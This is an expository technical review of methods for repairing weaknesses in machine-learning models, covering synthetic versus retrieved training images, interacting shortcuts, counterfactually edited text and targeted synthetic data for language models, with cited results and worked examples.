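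These percentages are hard to interpret because the held-out set contains only pictures the model had got wrong, so accuracy on it started at zero and could only rise. Any change to the last layer will correct some errors and make some correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy on 20,000 separate test pictures rose only from 76.3% to 76.7%, a net gain of 80 pictures.

The test errors come from the same collection as the held-out ones, so the repair should have corrected about 27% of them too, or roughly 1,290 pictures. The net gain was only 80, so the repair must also have caused the model to get about 1,210 pictures wrong that it previously got right. That would be about 6% of all the test pictures, or almost 8% of those the model had right before. By the same calculation, the generic prompts corrected about 510 test errors and introduced about 460, which suggests that most of the 10.7% came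 from errors moving from some pictures to others.

In Chegini and Feizi's experiments, raising $\lambda$ increased accuracy on the held-out failures but lowered it on the ordinary test pictures, which fits this estimate. They also conclude that more than a fifth of the errors in the main group of models came from wrong associations with backgrounds, but this doesn't follow, because pictures with no special background had corrected about a tenth of the errors. CLIP could also choose only from the list of unusual backgrounds, so it had to assign one even to a failed picture with an ordinary background.

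### Would real pictures have worked better?

Xu and colleagues left HiBug2, the later system by Chen and colleagues, out of their comparison because it retrieves real pictures from the web instead of generating them. A developer deciding how to repair a model would want to know how retrieval compares with generation.

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether generating training pictures for whole categories of object is any better than searching for relevant ones in the data the generator learned from. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, learned from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion web pictures with captions, so every picture it generates derives from that collection. They gathered generated and retrieved pictures to suit the task, kept the best-matching 30% of each, and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on one set or the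 other.

The clearest result was on recognizing aircraft models. Geng and colleagues fitted a new last layer on the benchmark's own training pictures, then measured test accuracy. It was 64.9% before any fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match the accuracy from 15,000 real ones. Across all five tasks, retrieved pictures did at least as well as generated ones, and fine-tuning on generated pictures sometimes lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

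Part of the problem was that the generated images got details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated A320s often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. The generator also introduced less visible artefacts. To test their effect, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which left the aircraft recognisable but added the artefacts. Even the lightest treatment reduced accuracy on aircraft. On ImageNet, where telling a cat from a flute doesn't require such fine detail, only stronger treatment reduced accuracy.

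This is strong evidence for retrieving real pictures when they exist, but weaker evidence against SafeFix, because pictures of sad, brown-skinned people with red hair may be nearly absent from any collection. Even for aircraft, a caption search through two billion pictures produced only 139,000 usable ones, and a rare combination of attributes would produce far fewer. Geng and colleagues suggest generating the combinations that the generator's training data lacks, but they didn't test this.

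### Newer generators made worse training data

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that this gap widened as generators improved. They had thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 each produce 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each model's set, with no real pictures, and tested it on real photographs. The table shows some of the results for prompts containing only the category name.

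| Training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline isn't perfectly steady, but training on pictures from the oldest generator gave the best results, and training on pictures from one of the newest gave the worst. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures recognised almost every new picture from the same generator, but the pictures it learned from varied little within each category. Object detection and segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel) showed the same downward trend.

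Adamkiewicz and colleagues quantified this sameness with density and coverage, two measures that Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020. Both start by drawing a neighbourhood $B_i$ around each of $N$ real pictures in a space where similar pictures lie close together. Its radius is the distance to the $k$-th nearest real picture. For $M$ generated pictures $y_j$,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_j \in B_i]$$

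$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } y_j \in B_i]$$

Density is high when the generated pictures fall where real ones are crowded together. Coverage is the share of real pictures that have at least one generated picture nearby.

Suppose there are 100 real photographs of dogs and a generator produces 100 pictures of nearly the same golden retriever on a lawn. With $k=5$, if each generated picture falls into the neighbourhoods of the same ten photographs, density is $100 \times 10 / (5 \times 100) = 2$ and coverage is 10%. Two large, equally sized sets drawn from the same source would have a density of about 1 and a coverage of about 97%. Each generated picture looks realistic, but together they give a classifier no training examples like the dogs in the other 90 photographs.

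Many of the generators that did badly had high density and low coverage, as in this example. Others, such as Stable Diffusion XL, scored low on both, which means their pictures differed greatly from real photographs. Classifiers did best with generators that had higher coverage and lower density.

### Texture and the wording of the prompt

Newer generators follow instructions more closely, which appears to be part of the problem. If the prompt is only the word "broom", they tend to return a clean, centred broom in front of a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore also had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and used the descriptions as prompts. Coverage and accuracy both improved, most of all for the generators that had done worst when given only the object's name. But the descriptions came from real photographs, which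 someone who needs generated pictures may not have.

Longer prompts did little to improve the texture of generated images. To separate texture from shape, the researchers trained one kind of classifier on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and surface detail. They trained another that was limited to patches of nine by nine pixels, too small to show an object's shape. The gap between generated and real data was much narrower for depth maps than for patches, and detailed prompts barely improved the patch results.

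Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of a picture and expands it at the end, and this process alone causes some of the damage. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs this way, without generating anything new, and trained classifiers on the results, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%. For classifiers that saw only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. SafeFix uses the same version of Stable Diffusion, so its edited faces probably lose fine detail too.

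*On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (Yamaguchi and Fukuda, 2023) suggests why generated images cluster around typical cases. The study used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Yamaguchi and Fukuda added noise to real pictures for some number of steps out of 100, used the model to remove it, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell from 89.5% with untouched pictures to 87.4% after 50 steps and 84.2% with fully generated ones. Each noise-removal step moves a picture toward what is most probable, so many steps bring it closer to a typical truck or cat.

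This is a problem for repair because weak spots often lie at the edge of the data, where the generator is least likely to produce a correct image without firm guidance. The same problem helps explain why editing worked better than text prompts in SafeFix. Outlines from thousands of different photographs force the generator to produce many poses and layouts that it otherwise wouldn't.

### Adding generated pictures to real ones

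Training a classifier only on generated pictures is a much harder test than adding a few to a real training set. SafeFix added 1,000 generated faces to 80,000 real ones and 100 generated objects to 10,400 real ones, or about 1% in each case, so the classifier still learned what faces and backpacks look like from photographs. The collapse to 9.9% accuracy with Qwen-Image is therefore not direct evidence about this kind of repair.

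Generated images make up a much larger share of the weak slice than of the whole training set. With about ten real examples of red hair, brown skin and sadness and 1,000 generated ones, 99% of the training examples of this combination are generated. If the generated faces all look alike, the classifier may improve on them without improving much on real people. Checking this requires real test images of the slice, which are usually scarce when the slice needs generated training data.

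When researchers adapt the generator to the task, mixing can help across the board. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the target dataset. They prompted it with a caption and an average of the category's image features, and started from a real picture instead of pure noise. They then doubled the training set by adding as many generated pictures as there were real ones. Accuracy improved on all seven datasets they tried:

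| Dataset | Real pictures only | Real and generated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 categories | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Bird species | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Car models | 89.5% | 90.3% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Satellite images | 97.6% | 98.9% |

The gain was smallest on the full ImageNet, which already has 1.3 million real pictures. Accuracy also rose by about a point on each of four harder variants of ImageNet, including one made up of sketches. The table shows that generated data needn't damage a classifier, even when it makes up half of the training set. It doesn't show how well the method repairs a weak spot, because none of the generated pictures targeted one.

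Geng and colleagues had found the opposite for aircraft. Adding generated pictures to their 139,000 retrieved ones gave lower accuracy than using the retrieved pictures alone. The most likely reason is that they used Stable Diffusion without further training, with captions written by a language model, while Yuan and colleagues taught it what the target pictures look like.

Starting from a real picture helped most. In tests with only generated pictures, this step alone raised accuracy on the 100-category dataset from 66.0% to 76.3%, while fine-tuning the generator alone raised it to 73.3%. With all the improvements combined, Yuan and colleagues reached 70.9% on the full ImageNet by training the classifier only on generated pictures, and 76.0% with ten times as many. The best earlier method using the same generator reached 54.1%. The low scores that Adamkiewicz and colleagues report are therefore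 partly due to using unmodified generators with short prompts.

### Medical images

The case for generated images is strongest in medicine, because real scans are hard to find and share. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images. A classifier trained on the generated images did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION, the reverse of the result for aircraft.

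In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues applied the idea to under-represented patients. They trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and generated extra examples of the conditions and groups that the real data lacked. Adding these to the real images made diagnosis more accurate for the under-represented groups. The benefit was greatest on images that differed from the training data, such as those from another hospital, which medical classifiers often get wrong.

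The generator still has to learn what a condition looks like from existing scans. If a hospital has only a handful of cases, the generator may produce variations on those few patients, or healthy-looking scans labeled with the condition. The generated images are also harder to check. A general vision-language model can tell whether someone's hair is red, but it may take a radiologist to decide whether a generated X-ray shows a small lung collapse, and saving radiologists' time was one of the reasons for generating the data.

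## Why correcting one shortcut can expose another

Repairs usually target one shortcut at a time, but a model can rely on several. A chest X-ray classifier might use both chest drains and a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, and a developer who has noticed only the drains will correct only for those. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many methods that made a model rely less on one shortcut made it rely more on another.

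### Cars, alleys and cows

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures that each show a car against a background, with an object to its right. The model must classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a pickup truck. The background matches the car's type in 95% of the training pictures (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck). The object also matches in 95% (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). The two matches are independent, so the background and object both suggest the wrong type in only 0.25% of the 8,000 training pictures, or about 20.

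The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and then with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. They varied which labels GroupDRO received. The accuracies below are calculated from the gaps they report, averaged over six runs.

| Labels given to GroupDRO | Same mix as in training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
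| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Training with background labels alone raised accuracy by 9.5 points on pictures where only the background misleads, but lowered it by 17.3 points where only the object does. Using object labels alone had the opposite effect, of about the same size. When the pictures are sorted by car and background, the object still matches the car in 95% of them, so the model probably loses the background as an easy clue and relies more on the object.

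Worst-group accuracy would not show this, because accuracy in the worst group, where both clues mislead, rose by more than ten points with either set of labels. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate figure for each shortcut. Even with both sets of labels, accuracy on the training mix fell by six points, and accuracy in the group where only the background misleads ended up slightly below that of the unrepaired model.

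Retraining only the last layer produced a milder version of the same pattern. When this retraining used only object labels, accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 82.2% to 78.3%.

Methods that work without shortcut labels ran into the problem too, because a network learns different shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, the model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice gives more weight to whatever a briefly trained model gets wrong, so its effect depended on when that brief training ended:

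- After one pass, accuracy rose to 87.8% where only the background misleads and fell to 82.6% where only the object does.
- After two passes, the figures were 71.3% and 89.3%.
- After 40 to 60 passes, as the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports, the result was almost the same as with ordinary training.

The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, so the model does use the watermark as a shortcut. They then tried to reduce the model's reliance on texture by training on pictures with altered textures. After this training, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so the difference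 is three pictures, and the drop in overall accuracy caused by the watermark hardly changed (25.9 points against 25.4).

The paper's own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, its accuracy was 90.8% on pictures where both clues mislead and at least 94% where only one does. But the developer has to know every shortcut in advance and be able to alter each one.

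### Why it happens in a simple model

Li and colleagues called for a theory of the effect. Two years later, *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for correcting several shortcuts in transformer models, still described the interactions between shortcuts as unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation, but it is a new preprint by a single author, and its theory of shortcuts covers only a simplified linear model. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped formulate the claims, draft the proofs and design the experiments. Readers can check the central rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem in a few lines, but the experiments still need replication.

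The model has two equally common labels, one true feature and some shortcuts. Each feature points to one of the labels, and once the label is fixed, the features vary independently. If a feature points to the right label with probability $p$, observing it multiplies the odds of that label by $p/(1-p)$. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each feature has a strength

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

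and the model adds up the strengths for each label. Logistic regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of features, learns exactly these strengths if it has unlimited data. To correct a shortcut, the developer edits the training examples until the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time. Its $p$ is then 0.5 and its strength is zero.

Take a group of cases in which the true feature is right and certain shortcuts mislead. The model classifies the group correctly when

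$$M = s_{\text{true}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncorrected,}\\ \text{agree}}} s_j - \sum_{\substack{\text{uncorrected,}\\ \text{mislead}}} s_j > 0$$

Suppose the true feature is right 80% of the time (strength 1.386), shortcut A 90% (2.197) and shortcut B 85% (1.735). The table gives the margin $M$ for each group.

| Corrected | Neither misleads | Only A misleads | Only B misleads | Both mislead |
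|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.318 | 0.924 | 1.849 | −2.546 |
| B | 3.584 | −0.811 | 3.584 | −0.811 |
| A | 3.121 | 3.121 | −0.348 | −0.348 |
| A and B | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

Before any repair, the model is right on the group where only A misleads, but only because B and the true feature together outweigh A. If the developer corrects B alone, the model gets this group wrong, because A is stronger than the true feature and the model now follows A. The worst group's margin rises from −2.546 to −0.811, which looks like progress, but the model still gets that group wrong. Correcting B alone therefore breaks one group and fixes none. Correcting A alone breaks the group where only B misleads. The model gets every group right only when the developer corrects both.

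In general, correcting a shortcut makes the model fail on a group if the shortcut was helping on that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's strength.

The complete repair also lowers accuracy on data like the training set. The original model takes a majority vote of the three features, which is right 94.1% of the time. The repaired model uses only the true feature and is right 80% of the time. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably reject the repair.

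Shortcuts need correcting only until the true feature is stronger than all the uncorrected ones combined. In one of Alavi's simulations, the true feature was right 80% of the time and three shortcuts were right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Correcting only the strongest shortcut made the model fail on two groups. Correcting the two strongest was enough, because the remaining one, with a strength of 0.405, was weaker than the true feature. Starting with the strongest shortcut keeps the number of corrections as low as possible.

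### When an edit changes the answer

So far, every edit has changed only the shortcut, but an image generator may change other things too. When asked to replace a forest road with an alley, it might also turn the truck into a sedan, while the label stays "country car". If the validator accepts the picture, the model trains on a wrong label. Alavi calls this a false accept. SafeFix's validator checks every edited picture to prevent this.

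If a share $\delta$ of the training examples are false accepts, the true feature agrees with the label less often, namely with probability $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. All groups stay right as long as

$$\delta < \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

Here $R$ is the combined strength of the uncorrected shortcuts, and $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$ converts a strength back into a probability. With a single uncorrected shortcut, $\sigma(R)$ is the share of cases in which that shortcut is right. If the true feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 70%, the model can tolerate up to $(0.9 - 0.7)/0.8 = 25\%$ false accepts. This limit drops to about 6% if the shortcut is right 85% of the time, and rises to 50% if no uncorrected shortcut is left. A developer who has corrected most of the shortcuts can therefore use a less reliable validator.

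This formula assumes noisy data, in which every feature is sometimes wrong. If the training data is otherwise noiseless, a single false accept can reduce worst-group accuracy to zero. Suppose the background matches the car in every training picture and the developer has corrected only the object. Now a false accept shows a sedan on a forest road with the label "country car". A model that judges by the car and the background can't fit this example and also give a real sedan on a forest road the correct label, "urban car". If training continues until the model fits every example, it has to fit the false one too. The background agrees with the label in every picture, including the false accept, while the car now has one exception. The linear model therefore ends up relying on the background alone and gets every car on a misleading background wrong. In Alavi's simulation, worst-group accuracy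 fell to zero after 873 training steps, when the model fitted the one false accept among 1,000 examples.

Regularisation helps because it makes getting one odd example wrong add less to the training objective than reorganising the model's weights to fit it. The worst case also requires that the uncorrected shortcut never misleads the model in training. One genuine, correctly labelled picture of a sedan on a forest road would make the model give some weight to the car again, and most real datasets probably contain a few such pictures.

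### Does the rule hold for deep networks?

Alavi tested the theory on networks trained to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. The pictures carried four artificial marks (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which matched the label 95% of the time. After ordinary training, accuracy was 99.2% on similar pictures and 0% in the worst group. Alavi then corrected every combination of marks, with five training runs for each.

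Correcting one more mark changed a group's accuracy significantly in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes went in the predicted direction. Accuracy dropped by an average of 32.7 points when the newly corrected mark had been helping the model and another mark was still misleading it. With all four marks corrected, worst-group accuracy reached 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone in this setup.

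One prediction was that a group's accuracy would not change if the developer had already corrected all the marks that mislead in that group, but accuracy in such groups fell by 8.5 points. Alavi's explanation is that the network often misjudged the animal and had needed the helpful marks to get those cases right. False accepts also reduced accuracy more gradually than the linear theory suggests. With all marks corrected, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% as false accepts rose to 30%, with no sharp threshold.

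In another test, the pictures carried eight marks and Alavi corrected four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points in the groups where only the uncorrected marks were misleading, so the network hadn't learned to ignore artificial marks in general.

The side effects were similar but smaller on more realistic pictures. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds and added a watermark as another shortcut. Correcting only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where the watermark misleads, and correcting only the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where the background misleads. Correcting both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. These drops of four to six points are far smaller than the 17 or 18 points in UrbanCars, and they may be a better guide to what happens with a network that already recognises birds well.

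Using the error formula, Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% false accepts with only the background corrected, but 5% was enough to cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The original formula assumes equally common labels, but the rarer kind of bird made up only 21% of the pictures. A version that accounts for this gives a tolerance of 3%, which fits the results. Alavi derived it after the first prediction failed, so it still needs a test on new data.

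### Exact edits and generated edits

Alavi built a repair method around these results and named it PEEL, for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn. It works in rounds:

1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background, and apply them to pictures.
2. Let a validator reject edits that seem to change the true content.
3. Measure how much each kind of edit shifts the model's score, compared with harmless edits such as mirroring the picture.
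4. Audit a sample of the accepted edits, and drop any kind that changes the true content too often.
5. Retrain on the remaining edits, and repeat until no edit shifts the score more than the harmless ones do.

PEEL searches for changed scores because when a model relies on several shortcuts, editing one may not change its answer. In the worked example, when all three features agree, an edit that reverses A lowers the margin from 5.318 to 0.924 but leaves the answer the same. In the test with eight marks, a search for changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while the search for changed scores found all eight marks. On the birds with watermarks, worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

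Those experiments used exact edits. Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate layers, so a program could swap the background without changing the bird. Developers with ordinary photographs usually need an image generator to make such changes. In a further version of PEEL, a language model compares the classifier's mistakes with its confident correct predictions and proposes shortcuts the classifier may be using. It then either picks from a list of exact edits or sends instructions to an image generator. The table shows worst-group accuracy and includes, for comparison, last-layer retraining (deep feature reweighting), which needs group labels.

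| Dataset | Ordinary training | PEEL, exact edits | PEEL, generated edits | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Birds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

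Spawrious is a set of dog pictures in which the location is the shortcut. The one-to-one version pairs each breed with one location, and the many-to-many version pairs groups of breeds with groups of locations.

Exact edits performed much better wherever they were available, but the language model chose them from a list that included only edits suited to these benchmarks, so it had no wrong answers to choose. Generated edits beat ordinary training in five of the six tests but did worse than last-layer retraining in four, sometimes by a wide margin. A developer who has group labels should probably try last-layer retraining first.

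The generator's main fault was leaving the shortcut in place. It rarely damaged the birds or cars, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. Suppose that in the linear model a background matches the label 95% of the time. If edits reverse it in 14% of the pictures, it still matches in 82% of them and keeps about half its strength. If they reverse it in 43%, it matches in 56% and has little strength left. A validator therefore has to check that the shortcut changed and that the true content stayed the same. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, the problem came earlier, when the audit removed the one edit that changed gender directly. In two of three runs, no edit survived.

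### Edited examples in text

The image edits change the shortcut and keep the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, did the reverse with text. They paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and vice versa, with no unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one editor changed "worst ever" scenes to "wildest ever" scenes and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

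The editors usually leave the genre alone, so the word "horror" now appears in both a negative review and its positive twin, and it stops predicting the label. This works even if nobody has identified "horror" as a shortcut. In the linear model, such pairs reduce the strength of everything the editors left untouched, which should correct many shortcuts at once.

On film reviews this worked fairly well. A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews was right on 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. Training on both the originals and their edited twins raised these figures to about 82% and 92%. For a fairer comparison with equal amounts of data, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half edited. Including edited reviews gave higher accuracy on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), Yelp reviews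 (89.4% against 85.3%) and Twitter posts (82.9% against 79.3%), but slightly lower accuracy on the original film reviews (88.5% against 90.2%).

The gains did not carry over to a harder task. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits for language inference, which has three possible labels (entailment, contradiction or neutral). *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared three training sets by testing models on sentences from a wider range of sources. The sets were 1,700 original sentence pairs, those pairs plus their edited versions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 unedited pairs. Models trained with the edits did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on the 8,300 unedited pairs. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to collect edits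 as training data if making an edit takes as long as writing a new example.

Huang and colleagues found a result that resembles the Whac-A-Mole effect. They appended "and false is not true" to test sentences, which adds a negation without changing the meaning. The model trained on edited data did worse on this test than the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. They suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and the label "contradiction". This is plausible because adding or removing a negation is an easy way to change a label, and Kaushik and colleagues had found that it was one of the common edits.

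The edits were also repetitive. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, against 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the weak results to this limited variety. If most editors change an adjective, the model learns to rely on adjectives and ignore the rest of the sentence. The rest may include genuine clues that no editor happened to change, such as a remark about leaving the cinema early. Because the method can't distinguish these clues from shortcuts, it weakens the model's reliance on both.

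If limited variety is the problem, freer edits should help, and some evidence suggests they do. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews so that the new text resembled the original but differed in more than a few words. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on edits made by hand.

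Alavi's one experiment with text also favours variety. It used HANS, a set of inference questions on which guessing scores 50% and models that rely on word overlap do badly. Ordinary training scored 59.0%. Training on all twelve of Alavi's kinds of rewrite scored 64.7%, compared with 62.3% to 62.8% for the methods that first selected the most relevant kinds.

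## Generating text and tasks for a language model's weak skills

When a language model can't apply a tax rule to new facts, practice helps more than removing a shortcut. In the repair loop, developers usually use a generator to write new problems for the model's weakest skills. Either a stronger model (the teacher) supplies the answers, or a program checks the weaker model's own attempts.

If the model then scores higher, targeting may not be the reason. More than half of AdaVision's gain didn't depend on targeting, and a language model may also gain by imitating the teacher, whatever the topic. An equal-sized untargeted control can separate these effects if its problems come from the same teacher. The total gain then splits into two parts:

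$$\text{total gain} = (\text{untargeted} - \text{original}) + (\text{targeted} - \text{untargeted})$$

The left bracket holds the benefit of more data and of the teacher, and the right bracket holds the benefit of targeting.

### From failed criteria to weak skills

CRAFT, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, starts from questions with explicit grading criteria, such as citing the right statute. The finance data had 629 questions with 10,806 criteria, and the legal data had 532 questions with 9,637. A language model describes the ability each criterion tests, so criteria from different questions can end up in the same group.

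A clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions. A language model then names the groups and sorts them under broader headings, level by level, until they form a tree. Another model grades the target model's answers on each criterion, and each branch's score is the average pass rate of the criteria below it.

The search for weak skills starts at the top of the tree with a strict pass-rate threshold, then relaxes the threshold until it has enough branches. Selecting a branch excludes everything above and below it, so the skills don't overlap. The target may be broad for a weak model, such as reasoning about regulatory obligations, and narrower for a stronger one, such as applying rules against cross-border tax avoidance. The generator receives the branch's description, some examples and the neighbouring branches, which helps keep its output on the chosen skill.

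EvalTree sorts whole questions instead of criteria, so it can't distinguish different mistakes within an answer. It also searches for the narrowest useful description of a weakness. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic, EvalTree continues down the tree instead of reporting "algebra".

### Does targeting beat more data?

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 examples each, choosing the examples with CRAFT, with EvalTree or at random. The random version drew its seed questions from the same pool, without a tree or scores. All three versions used the same teacher, training settings and tests. The table shows average scores on six finance benchmarks and seven legal ones.

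| Model | Domain | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Legal | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Legal | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Legal | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

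Across the eight rows, CRAFT beat random selection by an average of 3.1 points, and EvalTree beat random selection by 0.7. Targeting whole questions therefore hardly helped here. CRAFT's lead comes mostly from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it ranges from 3.1 to 8.4 points. For the other two models, it is at most 1.4 points.

The small leads may be noise. The paper's error margins cover variation across repeated answers from one trained model, but not across repeated training runs. In a separate experiment on how to pick branches, CRAFT's standard method scored 50.4 on law with Qwen3-4B, against 53.0 in the main results. That 2.6-point difference is larger than any of the small leads. When the same experiment picked weak skills at a fixed depth of the tree, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 43.6 or 40.1 on law, depending on the depth. Random selection scored 46.9 in the main results, so targeting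 poorly chosen weaknesses may work less well than choosing at random.

The averages also hide some large losses. With CRAFT's data, Qwen3-8B scored 12.7 on FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, against 21.8 with random data. On TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, it scored 36.5 against 48.8. Gains in classifying the sentiment, policy stance and topic of financial texts offset these losses.

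Gupta and colleagues give no scores from before fine-tuning, so readers can't compute the left bracket or tell whether any of the three methods improved the models. On four-option questions from the American bar exam, where guessing scores 25%, Gemma-3-4B scored 23.8% with random data, 15.8% with EvalTree's and 24.2% with CRAFT's. A score as far below chance as 15.8% suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in a usable form. Some of the differences between methods may therefore reflect answer format rather than skill.

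The test was demanding in other respects. The diagnosis used long written answers, while the benchmarks used multiple choice, classification, extraction and numerical answers, so the models couldn't do well just by copying a style. But the paper only measures how far the repair spread to these benchmarks, and doesn't report whether pass rates rose on the weak skills themselves.

Every method used the same teacher, so CRAFT's lead can't come from the teacher. Part of the lead might come from the generator's instructions, since the random version had no skill descriptions. Generating data for randomly chosen branches of CRAFT's tree would show how much of the lead depends on targeting weak branches.

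Zeng and colleagues found a much larger benefit for EvalTree. On MATH, data generated for the weak skills it identified raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data generated for a generic skill such as "mathematical reasoning". They looked for weaknesses and measured the gain on the same kind of problem, whereas CRAFT's benchmarks used different kinds of problems from its diagnostic questions. A generic description is probably also a weaker control than random real questions, which give the generator more variety.

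### Filling thinly covered regions

A developer can also look for gaps in the training data instead of failed answers. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, used the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents a text internally. They did this with mathematics problems:

1. Compute an embedding for every problem in the fine-tuning data and compress it to two or three numbers, so that each problem becomes a point on a map.
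2. Slide a grid over the map and mark the cells that contain only a few problems.
3. Take two problems from opposite sides of such a cell and average their embeddings.
4. Have the model turn this average back into text, which gives a rough draft of a new problem.
5. Have a teacher, Mistral-Large, turn the draft and the two originals into a proper problem with a solution.

The idea depends on the model being less accurate in regions with few examples. The correlation between the number of examples in a region and the model's accuracy there was 0.81. Unusual problems may simply be harder, though, so the correlation doesn't prove that the shortage of examples causes the errors.

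This study did report accuracy before fine-tuning. The table shows percent accuracy after training on 4,500 generated problems. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Test | Before | Random seeds | Sparse regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B | GSM8K | 55.0 | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 74.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
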